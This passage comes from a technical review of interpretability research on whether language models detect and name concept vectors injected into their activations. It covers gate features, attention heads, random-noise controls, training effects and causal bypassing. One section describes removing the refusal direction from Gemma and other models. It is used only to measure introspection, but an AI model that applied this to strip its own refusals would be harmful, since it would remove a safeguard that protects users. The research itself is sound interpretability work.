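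They subtracted the average undetected vector from the average detected vector and scaled the result to length one. Call this direction d. Every concept vector v then splits into a component along d and a remainder r at right angles to it:

v = (v · d) d + r

Macar and colleagues exchanged the component along d between detected and undetected concepts, and separately exchanged the remainders. If only the component along d mattered, the first exchange would also swap the concepts' detection rates, and the second would leave them unchanged.

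| | Detected concepts | Undetected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along d taken from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder taken from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Each exchange had about half the effect that a full reversal would have had. The researchers then repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection rates in a regression. This time the remainder mattered more, which shows that detection depends on more than one direction. Exchanging the remainder cut detection of the detected concepts from 65.3% to 31.6%, while exchanging the component along the regression direction cut it only to 49.6%.

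To find other directions, the researchers removed the component along d from the detected concepts' vectors and computed the three main directions in which the remainders varied. These directions are orthogonal to d and to each other. Injecting along any one of them was enough to trigger detection, but detection varied with strength differently for each. Based on the words at the two ends of each direction, the researchers labeled the first "casual to formal", the second "concrete to abstract", and the third "emotions to careers".

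Each of the three directions also triggered detection with its sign reversed, as concept vectors had done in Claude. To test reversal on a larger scale, Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference both ways, as A − B and as B − A. The two vectors have exactly the same length and point in opposite directions. For a detector that computes a weighted sum and compares it with a positive threshold, at most one of the two can succeed:

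w · (A − B) = −w · (B − A)

Yet both signs of the difference triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, compared with only 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of undetected concepts. A single weighted sum can't explain the first result. Sensing size alone can't explain the gap between the two groups, unless the differences between detected concepts are much longer. A network could respond to both signs by having one neuron for each and adding their outputs. It would then detect a disturbance along certain axes, but not which way it pointed.

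### Do longer concept vectors get detected more often?

Macar and colleagues did not rescale their concept vectors to a common length. The average length was 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982, so vectors added at the same nominal strength differed considerably in length. This variation can be used to test whether models sense only the size of a perturbation. If they do, longer vectors should be easier to detect.

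Longer vectors tended to be detected slightly less often, with a rank correlation of −0.151 between length and detection rate (rank correlations run from −1 to 1). Longer vectors also tended to have smaller components along d, and when the researchers controlled for this, the correlation became slightly positive, at 0.161. The component along d predicted detection much better, with a rank correlation of 0.592, and still 0.550 after they controlled for length.

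Unequal vector lengths do not explain why some concepts are easier to detect than others in Gemma-3-27B, though this was a possible explanation for the same pattern in Claude. The test covers only a modest range of lengths, with a standard deviation about a fifth of the average, so it doesn't show that strength is irrelevant. Doubling the multiplier changes a vector's length far more than the choice of concept usually does.

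### Experiments in which models report noise

In contrast to these failures, OLMo 3 32B located most random vectors in Rubin and colleagues' test, and most of the eight models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested reported strong random noise.

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed models two sentences, added noise while the model processed one of them, and asked which one had been perturbed. With enough noise, all eight models answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. To check that the models weren't choosing the noisy sentence regardless of the question, the researchers asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy on these questions stayed above 95% over a range of noise levels at which the models could already locate the noise. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the model was picking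 the sentence that looked less probable.

This study and Zou and colleagues' study both tested Llama 3.1 8B, with opposite results for noise. One difference is the amount of independent noise. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed both sublayers of all 32 layers, so a 15-token sentence received 960 separate random vectors instead of one.

Detection seems more likely to depend on effects of the noise that add up, such as a general disruption of the sentence's processing, than on hitting one particular direction. In 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 960 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with a given direction, so having many vectors would not help much to hit it. Most models still reached 90% accuracy with only three tokens, and perturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all of them.

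The wording of the task may matter as much as the noise. Zou and colleagues ask for the position of an "externally added concept vector". A model that detected meaningless noise could reasonably answer "none", although the prompt also tells it to name the position of any external change. Fornasiere and colleagues ask which sentence was "perturbed", which also describes noise. Rubin and colleagues made the model choose one of nine sentences. They and Zou and colleagues both added vectors at an early layer, and the vectors were about equally long relative to the activations, so much of the difference between their results could be because Zou and colleagues allowed the model to answer "none".

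Researchers disagree on how a model should respond when a random vector is added. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which tests whether models can learn to detect added vectors, includes 50 random vectors per model, each with the same norm as a concept vector. It counts "no injection detected" as correct because the vectors have no semantic content, but the same answer would be a miss in a test of whether the model senses a disturbance.

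### Whether networks absorb random noise

A model can fail to report a random vector for two reasons. Later layers may carry a clear trace of the disturbance that the reporting mechanism does not respond to. Or the network may cancel or ignore the disturbance so early that nothing is left to report. In the second case, the selectivity is a property of the network as a whole, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model monitors itself.

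Research from 2024 makes the second possibility plausible. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B from two different prompts and moved in small steps from one to the other. They replaced the activation after the first layer with A + t(B − A), where t runs from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final output had moved:

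D(t) = ‖F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))‖

F stands for all the remaining layers. For two dissimilar prompts, D stayed almost flat at first, jumped near the middle, and flattened out again, whereas it would have risen steadily if the network responded evenly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, separated by sharp boundaries. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, and networks with random weights showed almost none. When the two prompts were nearly the same, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", D rose almost steadily, presumably because both activations lay in the same region.

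A random vector that leaves the activation inside its stable region would have little effect on the output. A concept vector of the same length might push the activation out of that region, because it points toward activations that the model produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 was more sensitive to perturbations toward real activations than to those in random directions.

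*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of writing style, steered Gemma-2-9B with a vector for using analogies. The vector raised the study's main score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged, even at twice that strength. The experiment did not involve introspection, but if random vectors have so little effect on behavior in general, it is less surprising that they fail to trigger reports of an injection.

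Stable regions are a poor explanation for Zou and colleagues' results, however. Their injections turned the activation by more than 70 degrees, which is a large change. Janiak and colleagues also name Gemma as the notable exception to their pattern, yet Gemma-3-12B, a later model in that family, was the only one that never located a random vector. If the exception extends to Gemma 3, this failure must have another cause. The explanation fits better where the injection was weaker relative to the activation, as may have been true of Lindsey's shorter random vectors.

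The choice of comparison direction can reverse a conclusion. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activations down into simpler components, and their errors had seemed to disturb GPT-2's predictions far more than they should. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared these errors with a better set of perturbation directions, and the effect no longer looked abnormal. A random direction may likewise be too easy a comparison for concept vectors. Random combinations of real activation differences would be harder, because they would lie in the dimensions where concept vectors are concentrated without representing a specific concept.

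### Three controls that are still missing

No study appears to have asked a model to report a change in an activation's length alone. One experiment could multiply the activation by a constant, such as 1.5, which would leave its direction unchanged. Another could add a vector and then rescale the result to the activation's original length, so that only the direction changes. If models reported only the change in direction, that would rule out the literal version of size-only sensing, in which the model reads the activation's norm. This result is likely, given how normalization works and how little Guda's change of length affected predictions, but Guda did not ask the models whether they noticed anything.

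The second control would match vectors by how much they disrupt the model, as Ferrara proposes and *All Quiet on the Neural Front* does for injected pain states. The concept-detection studies described here match them by length instead. If concept vectors still produced more reports than equally disruptive random vectors, the reporting mechanism itself would have to be selective.

Matching might be impossible at injection strengths like those Zou and colleagues used. Doubling the added vector from 6 to 12 times the activation's length increases the activation's rotation only from 81 to 85 degrees, so a longer random vector would hardly change the next layer's input. The experiment would work better with weaker injections, where adjusting the length still makes a difference.

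The third missing control is a full curve of detection against strength for single random directions. Zou and colleagues tested random vectors at one strength per model, and *Latent Introspection* held the strength fixed. A single strength can make a difference of degree look like a difference in kind. Suppose that a model detects half of all concept vectors at length 4 and half of all random vectors at length 12, and that both curves have the same shape:

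detection rate = L⁴ / (L⁴ + L₅₀⁴)

Here L is the vector's length and L₅₀ is the length at which the model detects half of the vectors. The model would detect 84% of the concept vectors and 6% of the random ones at length 6, but more than 90% of both at length 24. A test at length 6 alone would therefore make the model seem almost unable to detect random vectors.

Lindsey's result may be the lower end of the curve of detection rate against vector length, since Claude detected random vectors only at the greatest length tested. If the rate kept rising with longer vectors, random directions would just be harder to detect. If it leveled off at around 9% while the model could still write coherently, most random directions would be undetectable at any usable size.

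## How the network turns a perturbation into a report

The controls described so far compare what an experimenter puts into a model with what the model answers, so they cannot show how a vector added at one layer becomes a "yes" or a sentence number many layers later. Macar and colleagues traced that path for the yes/no question in Gemma-3-27B, and Zou and colleagues traced it for the task with ten labeled tokens in three smaller models. In both accounts, the components that control whether the model reports an injection are largely separate from those that determine which concept it names in the first task and which token position it gives in the second.

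### A default "no" in Gemma-3-27B

Both groups use activation patching. They run the model twice on the same prompt, once with an injection and once without, and save the activations from each run. They then repeat one run but replace a chosen component's output with its saved value from the other. If patching a component's clean output into the injected run stops the model from reporting the injection, the report depended on that component. If patching the component's output from the injected run into the clean run makes the model report an injection, the component can trigger a report by itself.

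Macar and colleagues tested every attention and feed-forward sublayer after the injection at layer 37. Replacing the output of layer 45's feed-forward network with its average over clean runs cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. This network was also the only component whose output from an injected run significantly raised detection in a clean run.

A feed-forward network is hard to interpret because each neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward network using a much larger set of features (262,000 per layer). Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most.

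To find the features that influence the answer, Macar and colleagues gave each one a score:

score = a · w · (u_yes − u_no)

Here a is the feature's activation, w is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions that raise the logits of the two answers. A negative score means the feature pushes the model toward "no". The researchers call the 200 features with the most negative scores gate features.

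The top-ranked gate feature is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO". In the experiment, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activation falls as the injection gets larger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the concept vector. A plot of activation against strength therefore looks like an inverted V. The correlation between its activation and the size of the injection is −0.851.

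Restoring the gate features to their clean activations while leaving the injection in place cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper calls this ablation, although it turns the features back up. Setting the gates to their reduced activations in a run without an injection made the model report one in at most 25.1% of trials. Doing the same two tests on the 200 features that push hardest toward "yes" had no measurable effect. Gemma seems to report an injection mainly because the injection weakens its default "no", not because anything promotes "yes".

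This mechanism looks a lot like an answer shift. The main gate responds to emphatic "no" in all kinds of text, so an injection that weakens the gate might make "yes" more likely on any question. Macar and colleagues think a general bias toward "yes" is hard to reconcile with their results, because no single direction explains detection. That rules out a simple link between certain vectors and "yes", but a more complex circuit could still weaken every default "no". Recording the gates during the same injections while the model answers "Is the Earth flat?" would help distinguish a mechanism specific to detection from a general shift toward "yes".

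### Many weak signals upstream

A gate feature whose activation falls in both directions must get its input from features that respond in simpler ways. Macar and colleagues looked for features that become more active as the injection grows, that correlate with detection and naming, and whose output suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these features, which they call evidence carriers. Most of the top-ranked carriers are in the layers just after the injection, with a peak at layer 38, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

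Some carriers are specific to a concept. A feature for geological terms responds to the "granite" vector, and one for astronomical phenomena responds to "constellations". Other carriers are generic. A feature for interjections and informal transitions responds to "bread", "trees", "monuments" and "constellations". Another, which normally marks the start of a direct answer, responds to "trees", "monuments", "orchids" and "granite".

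No small group of carriers is essential to detection. Detection fell gradually as more carriers were returned to their clean activations, from 38.6% to 13.8% with 441,000 restored. Restoring fewer than 200 gates had a similar effect. Copying all the carriers' activations into a clean run produced reports in only about 10.5% of trials.

To test whether the carriers act through the gates, the researchers reset the carriers to their clean activations during an injection at strength 4 and measured the main gate's activation for six concepts. The gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. This happened for "trees", which the model detects 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detects. The carriers therefore suppress the gate for both kinds of concept, though usually less for undetected ones.

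The main gate correlates much more strongly with the size of an injection (−0.851) than with whether the model detects it (−0.228). In this respect, the gate behaves more like a size sensor than the whole model does, so some of the model's selectivity must come from other gates or later processing. However, these correlations come from concept vectors, and a gate that closely tracks their size could still fail to respond to random vectors.

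The difference between detected and undetected concepts also changes between layers 37 and 45. Macar and colleagues took the average difference between the two groups' vectors at layer 37 and injected it during ordinary conversation. Gemma sounded more enthusiastic and assertive but not more surprised. The difference at layer 45, computed after the intervening layers had processed the injections, also made it sound much more surprised. Those layers may have added a signal of novelty that the concept vectors did not contain.

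### How strength can survive while identity is lost

A small artificial circuit with the same layout shows how a gate could register strength, ignore most random vectors and lose the identity of the concept. Suppose that carrier i responds to a direction uᵢ of length one, but only above a threshold of 1:

cᵢ = max(0, αv · uᵢ − 1)

Suppose also that the gate has an activation of 16 without an injection, and that the carriers subtract from it:

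g = max(0, 16 − Σ cᵢ)

The model outputs "yes" when g is below 5. The "bread" vector has a cosine of 0.5 with a food carrier, and the "granite" vector has a cosine of 0.5 with a geology carrier. Both have a cosine of 0.3 with a generic carrier for interjections. A random vector has a cosine of about 0.014 with each carrier, which is typical in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions.

| Injected vector | Gate at length 10 | Gate at length 15 | Gate at length 20 |
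|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Granite | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Random | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The gate's activation falls steadily as either concept vector gets longer, so a later layer could use it to estimate strength. But the layer could not use it to distinguish "bread" from "granite", because the sum does not preserve which carriers were active. The random vector has no effect because it never reaches any carrier's threshold. If every carrier had a counterpart for the opposite direction, subtracting the "bread" vector would also lower the gate's activation, producing the inverted V.

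Without the threshold, the tiny responses of the real network's hundreds of thousands of carriers to a random vector could add up to enough to suppress the gate. A very long random vector might push some carriers past their thresholds, which would fit Claude's few reports of random vectors at the greatest length tested. But normalization limits this effect by capping how much of a layer's input can lie along any one carrier's direction. In some models, a random vector might not reach the thresholds at any length, which could be why the models that Zou and colleagues tested did not respond to random vectors several times as long as the activations.

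The gate loses the concept's identity, but the carriers and the residual stream can still contain it. Macar and colleagues found evidence of this when Gemma only had to complete a reply that already claimed detection. Restoring the gates lowered its rate of correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, while returning the carriers to their clean activations lowered it to 38.3%.

It is unknown whether any model uses such a gate to judge how strong an injection is. Macar and colleagues recorded the gates at the last token of the prompt, but comparing the injections in two sentences requires a separate signal for each sentence.

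### What preference training adds

The pretrained version of Gemma-3-27B, which has only learned to predict text, cannot do the task. It reported an injected thought on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. OLMo-3.1-32B shows when the ability appears, because its developers have published versions from each stage of training. The pretrained version raised many false alarms, and so did the next version, which had learned to imitate good replies. The version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) was the first to combine almost no false alarms with a moderate detection rate. DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

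To find out what matters in this training, Macar and colleagues started from the version trained by imitation and trained it further in several ways, each time on the same 5,000 pairs.

| Further training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| A different method that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 points |
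| DPO with preferred and rejected replies mixed at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies reversed | −21.8 points |

A negative number means that the model reported an injected thought less often when there was one than when there was none. This may be partly because injections make garbled replies more common, and the grading counts garbled replies as failures to detect.

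The model needs to learn from the contrast between good and bad replies, but the replies don't have to be about any particular subject. Preference pairs about mathematics alone produced a gap of +7.8 points, and multilingual pairs alone produced +14.9. It is unclear why this training helps a model detect injections. Perhaps it teaches the model to reject false premises with a firm "no", which an injection can then suppress.

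The circuit also fits this idea, since the main gate's inverted V is much weaker in pretrained Gemma than in the final model. The researchers read the pretrained model's activations with transcoders trained on the final model, so a poor fit could explain some of the difference. But they also found no special role for layer 45 in the pretrained model when they patched whole sublayers, which requires no transcoder.

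### What removing the refusal direction changes

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this learned denial hides successful detections. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, then removed the activations' component along that direction at every layer. At strength 2, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which it both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

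A lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain this apparently large gain in sensitivity, in which case the modified model detects injections no better than the original. The new rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. The original model would have had the same d′ if it raised a false alarm on about one control trial in 850, which would probably show up as 0% in a test with a few hundred control trials.

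Removing the refusal direction widened the gap between detection and false alarms in five models from different families. The largest gains ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 points in Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly left the gap unchanged or narrowed it.

The researchers also trained the same five models on preference pairs in which the preferred reply affirmed having internal states, or something that plays the same role. This usually raised detection and kept false alarms near zero. Training for emotional language also raised detection but caused many false alarms, and training for cautious language had no effect. Whether a model denies having internal states therefore seems to matter more than the style of its replies.

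The gate features are distinct from the refusal mechanism. With the refusal direction removed, the main gate still had its inverted V, and layer 45 still had the largest effect on detection.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that, when added permanently at layer 29, raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 points without causing false alarms. With this vector in place, the main gate was suppressed from the start, and later layers contributed more to the answer. But the modified model recognized only 16.1% of the replies that someone else had written in its name, down from 36.3%. The vector apparently made Gemma more assertive without improving its self-knowledge in general.

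### Gate heads and router heads

In the test designed by Zou and colleagues, the injection affects only one of ten tokens, and the answer comes from a later position. Only attention can carry information from one position to the other. At each position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the key of every earlier token and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match better. It then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values.

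The researchers searched the middle layers for a set of 32 heads that, when patched together, had the greatest influence on whether the model named a position or answered "none". They call these gate heads. They searched separately for heads that could switch reports on and heads that could switch them off, and about half of the heads appeared in both sets. (Gate heads promote reports when they carry a signal from an injection, whereas an active gate feature in Gemma-3-27B blocks them.)

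To find what determines the position, they patched one head at a time with its clean output, but patching most heads had no effect. Accuracy dropped most when they patched one head in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, two in layer 24 of Qwen3-4B and two in layer 29 of Gemma-3-12B. After an injection, these heads, called router heads, attend more to the token right after the injected one, so earlier layers must already have copied some trace of the injection forward by one position.

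The table shows average results for the six kinds of position label. For the last three rows, the researchers started from a clean run, took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and took the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
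| "None" after an injection, gate heads set to clean outputs | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Same, with router heads set to outputs from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Any position named without an injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Any position named without an injection, gate heads set to injected outputs | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Mixed sources: names the router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
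| Mixed sources: names the gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Mixed sources: names any given other position | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

In the third row, the models mostly kept answering "none" even when the router heads were given their outputs from an injected run. This rules out a simpler explanation of the second row, that the gate heads, which are in earlier layers, influence reports only by changing what the router heads receive.

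With mixed sources, the models named the router heads' position about 8 to 13 times as often as the gate heads' position. The gate heads evidently carry information that a perturbation occurred, but little about where. The separation is incomplete, since the router heads also slightly affect whether the model names a position at all.

Zou and colleagues then forced the router heads to attend to a different token than they otherwise would. Qwen named the new position in 63.2% of trials and Llama in 70.0%, and both rarely named the injected position. Gemma named the new position in only 36.0% of trials and the injected position in 27.6%, so it probably has other routes for this information.

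### Reading a change matters more than its size

Some concept vectors are much easier to locate than others, even though all of them have the same length relative to the activation. Zou and colleagues looked for the reason in the gate heads. The score that a head gives to a token is

s = k · q / √d

where k is the token's key, q is the query and d is the number of entries in each. An injection that changes the key by Δk changes the score by Δk · q / √d, plus a contribution from any change in the query. A large change in the key has no direct effect if it is at right angles to the query, so size and alignment can vary independently.

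The largest component of the changes in the keys at the ten positions accounted for 65% to 81% of the response. The table gives the ratio between 100 well-located concepts and 100 poorly located ones.

| Well-located relative to poorly located concepts | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change in the keys | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| How strongly the query reads it | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
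| Resulting change in score at the right position | 5.31 | 1.76 | 2.34 |

The final ratio is larger than the product of the first two because the response to well-located concepts is also more concentrated on the right position. The values follow the same pattern, with main components that were 1.04 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts but aligned 1.13 to 3.85 times as well with the heads' attention.

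These components contribute to the reports. Removing the five largest from each gate head's output reduced correct answers for the well-located concepts from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. The evidence that alignment matters more than size is still correlational. Testing this directly would require rotating a change in the keys toward or away from the query without altering its length.

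If the correlation is causal, it explains why detection depends on the direction of the change, without the heads having to represent what the concepts mean. A gate head responds when a change matches its query, much as the carriers in Gemma-3-27B each respond to changes along their own particular directions.

### Attention shifts in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues studied attention in the same Llama model, but with whole sentences instead of single tokens. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2, at strength 6, and measured the increase in each head's attention from the last token to each sentence. They checked whether the injected sentence had the largest increase, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

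In layer 3, it happened on every trial for all 32 heads. The average was between 67% and 97% in layers 4 to 8, then declined to 37% in layers 20 to 31. The 13% for layers 0 to 2 is uninformative because attention there cannot yet have changed.

The perfect score in layer 3 shows that a trace of the injection is easy to find, but it doesn't show that all 32 heads help produce the answer. Hahami and colleagues measured attention but did not patch or remove any heads. Zou and colleagues did, and found that most individual heads in this model made no difference to the reported position.

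Hahami and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see when the answer forms. The correct sentence number scored highest of the five in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. This roughly agrees with the location of the gate heads in layers 13 to 16 and the router head in layer 17. The model can apparently attend to the disturbance almost immediately, but needs many more layers to convert it into a sentence number.

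They conclude that the model uses general-purpose attention rather than a specialized circuit for introspection. The router head that Zou and colleagues found is consistent with this, since the head might also select positions in ordinary tasks.

### Detectors created by training

Fine-tuning can make detection far more reliable. Rivera and Africa, in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts and name them. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9%, and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. None of the models reported an injection in tests without one.

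The researchers examined how Gemma 2 9B, after training, turns a perturbation into a report. They injected vectors at layer 28 and measured the disturbance at every later layer by subtracting the clean residual stream from the injected one. They averaged the disturbance at the last layer, layer 41, over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine between the disturbance and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 (nearly 80 degrees apart) to 0.75 at layer 41 (about 41 degrees).

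Some convergence at the last layer is unavoidable, because different disturbances that all lead to the same first word must have similar effects there. The gradual rise over 13 layers is more informative, and so is a further experiment. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the final disturbance from the original vector:

Δ = Av + b

Adding the predicted disturbance at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from a normal injection at layer 28. Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, below the 0.348 without any injection. So the layers between 28 and 41 are needed to turn the vector toward a direction that produces a report.

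For anger, this transformation removed most of the connection to the concept and strongly favored "Yes" over "No". Some of a concept's identity remains, however. At a cosine of 0.75, the component perpendicular to the detection direction is about 66% as long as the whole perturbation, and the trained Gemma model still named 78.2% of new concepts.

*Steering Awareness* also tested whether the trained model could detect vectors that other methods produced for the same concepts. These vectors all had the same length as the training vectors.

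| How the vector was made | Cosine with the training vector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection clearly depends on direction as well as length. But none of the methods gave a cosine between 0.29 and 0.70, so the results cannot show whether detection declines gradually or suddenly in that range. The model's failure to detect random vectors is partly due to training, because one in eight training examples paired a random vector with the answer that nothing was detected. The model was not trained to ignore principal components, so its failure to detect them is better evidence that the detector is narrow.

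A trained detector is weak evidence about how untrained models work. A formula of the same kind predicted the final disturbance almost as well before training, but adding that prediction to the trained model did not trigger a report. The model already transformed injected vectors in a regular way, and training changed the direction they ended up in.

### Attention or feed-forward networks?

The two circuit analyses seem to conflict over which parts of the network matter. Macar and colleagues found that replacing the output of a whole attention sublayer hardly affected detection. None of the 50 heads that seemed most likely to matter added useful information about which concepts the model would detect. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, could switch reports on and off by patching attention heads.

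The position of the injection explains much of this. Macar and colleagues follow Lindsey's procedure, in which the vector is also present at the token where the answer begins. A feed-forward network can process it there without attention. Zou and colleagues inject at one token and read the answer at another, so attention has to carry the signal from the first to the second. They did not study the feed-forward networks, which may also contribute at each position.

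Another reason is that Macar and colleagues replaced one attention sublayer at a time. If several heads in different layers carry the same information, replacing one sublayer has little effect because the other heads still supply it. Zou and colleagues patched 32 heads across several layers together. With 16 or fewer, the heads they selected did not clearly outperform random heads from the same layers in all three models, so tests of single heads would have missed the effect.

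The trained detector in *Steering Awareness* shows the same redundancy. Removing the five most important heads in any layer changed detection by less than 3%, but holding all attention outputs in layers 29 to 41 at their clean values lowered the detection probability for "anger" from 0.723 to 0.393, close to the 0.348 without an injection. The injection was at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, so attention did not have to carry the vector from one position to another. Attention can still affect detection in this case because an injection also changes the query, and thus what a head retrieves from earlier tokens.

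Zou and colleagues also object that transcoders only approximate the network, so the features found with them may not match its real computation. This is a fair concern about the carriers and gate features, but not about the importance of layer 45, which Macar and colleagues established by patching the original feed-forward network.

Both accounts could be correct, with attention heads collecting signs of a disturbance and feed-forward networks using them to weaken the model's "no". To test this, researchers could patch groups of heads together in Gemma-3-27B, and patch the feed-forward networks in the ten-token task. They could also remove the vector before the question, as *Latent Introspection* does. If the same gate features still became less active, they would be responding to evidence that attention had retrieved from earlier tokens, not just to a vector at the position where the model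 answers.

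## Whether models can name or use what was added

In Gemma-3-27B, the gate features that control whether the model reports an injection have little influence on which concept it names, so a correct name must come mostly from another mechanism. The model could name the concept without detecting the injection, because a "bread" vector by itself makes the word "bread" more likely.

### Causal bypassing

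Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing in their post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Researchers usually test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. The test fails if the change also affects the report by another route. Their example is the "bread" vector.

They originally argued that detection does not have this problem. Their example was a vector representing text in capital letters. Such a vector has nothing to do with injection, so they saw no direct way for it to make the model answer "yes". They therefore considered correct naming much less informative than correct detection.

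A commenter then suggested such a route, using the example of a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. The patient in the scene can say that they see an aardvark, but only after answering "yes" when the surgeon asks whether they feel anything. Similarly, an injected vector might push the model toward talking about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a chance to do so. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a correction to their post.

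If this explanation is right, the model should stop claiming detection when it can talk about bread without doing so. Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and got similar results. Macar and colleagues used the same wording on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, and also tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized mentioning any concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, so an urge to talk about the concept is unlikely to explain most detections.

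In Gemma-3-27B, concept vectors with a larger component along the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts also tend to promote their own word more strongly (rank correlation 0.605). The concepts the model detects may therefore tend to be those it is most likely to mention.

### Mostly apples

Lederman and Mahowald ran four tests to find out where the names come from. They argue that the detector is content-agnostic, meaning it registers an anomaly but not what the anomaly is about, and that correct names come only from steering.

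Qwen3-235B claimed detection but named the wrong concept in 4,733 replies, and in 3,542 of them (74.8%) the concept was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models' other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

In Qwen, "apple" seems to be something like a default word. The model gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.1% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% in reply to "Name a word" and gives "Cloud" a higher one, so its "apple" answers need another explanation.

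These guesses show that both models often invent an answer. They do not prove that no information about the concept reached the detector, partly because the grading was very lenient. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader, another language model, to accept anything in the same semantic neighborhood, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow". A guess was wrong only if it was clearly unrelated to the injected concept, so wrong guesses are unrelated partly by definition.

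Suppose a model identifies the general topic of the vector in 30% of the replies where it claims to detect one, and says "apple" in the rest. The grader would count the 30% as correct, and the wrong guesses would look exactly like those of a model that never had any information about the topic. A better test would measure how similar every guess, right or wrong, is to the injected concept, and compare the result with the similarity when the concepts are shuffled between trials. Even then, related guesses could come from the vector steering the model's output.

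Wrong guesses are better evidence about a detector's output than about its input. For example, the gate in Gemma-3-27B receives information about content from its evidence carriers but still cannot pass on the name of what was added.

### Priming, stopping early and timing

In the second test, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the assistant's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than detection. For injections at layer 40 in Llama, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct naming from 8.1% to 17.4%. Among replies that claimed detection, the share with the right name therefore rose from about 28% to 48%. In Qwen, naming rose by at most 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4 points.

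The model can evidently take a name from the conversation once it has decided that there was an injection, so naming can improve without an equal improvement in detection. This doesn't show that naming normally works this way, because in most trials the conversation contains no name to copy.

The gain in detection is harder to explain if the detector ignores content. The odd word alone did not cause the gain, since neither model reported an injection when the word appeared without the vector. Perhaps the model detects that the word and the vector match, or perhaps any odd word makes it more likely to report a disturbance it has already detected. Priming the model with "Boulder." while injecting "bread" would distinguish these explanations. If detection rose just as much, the match would not matter.

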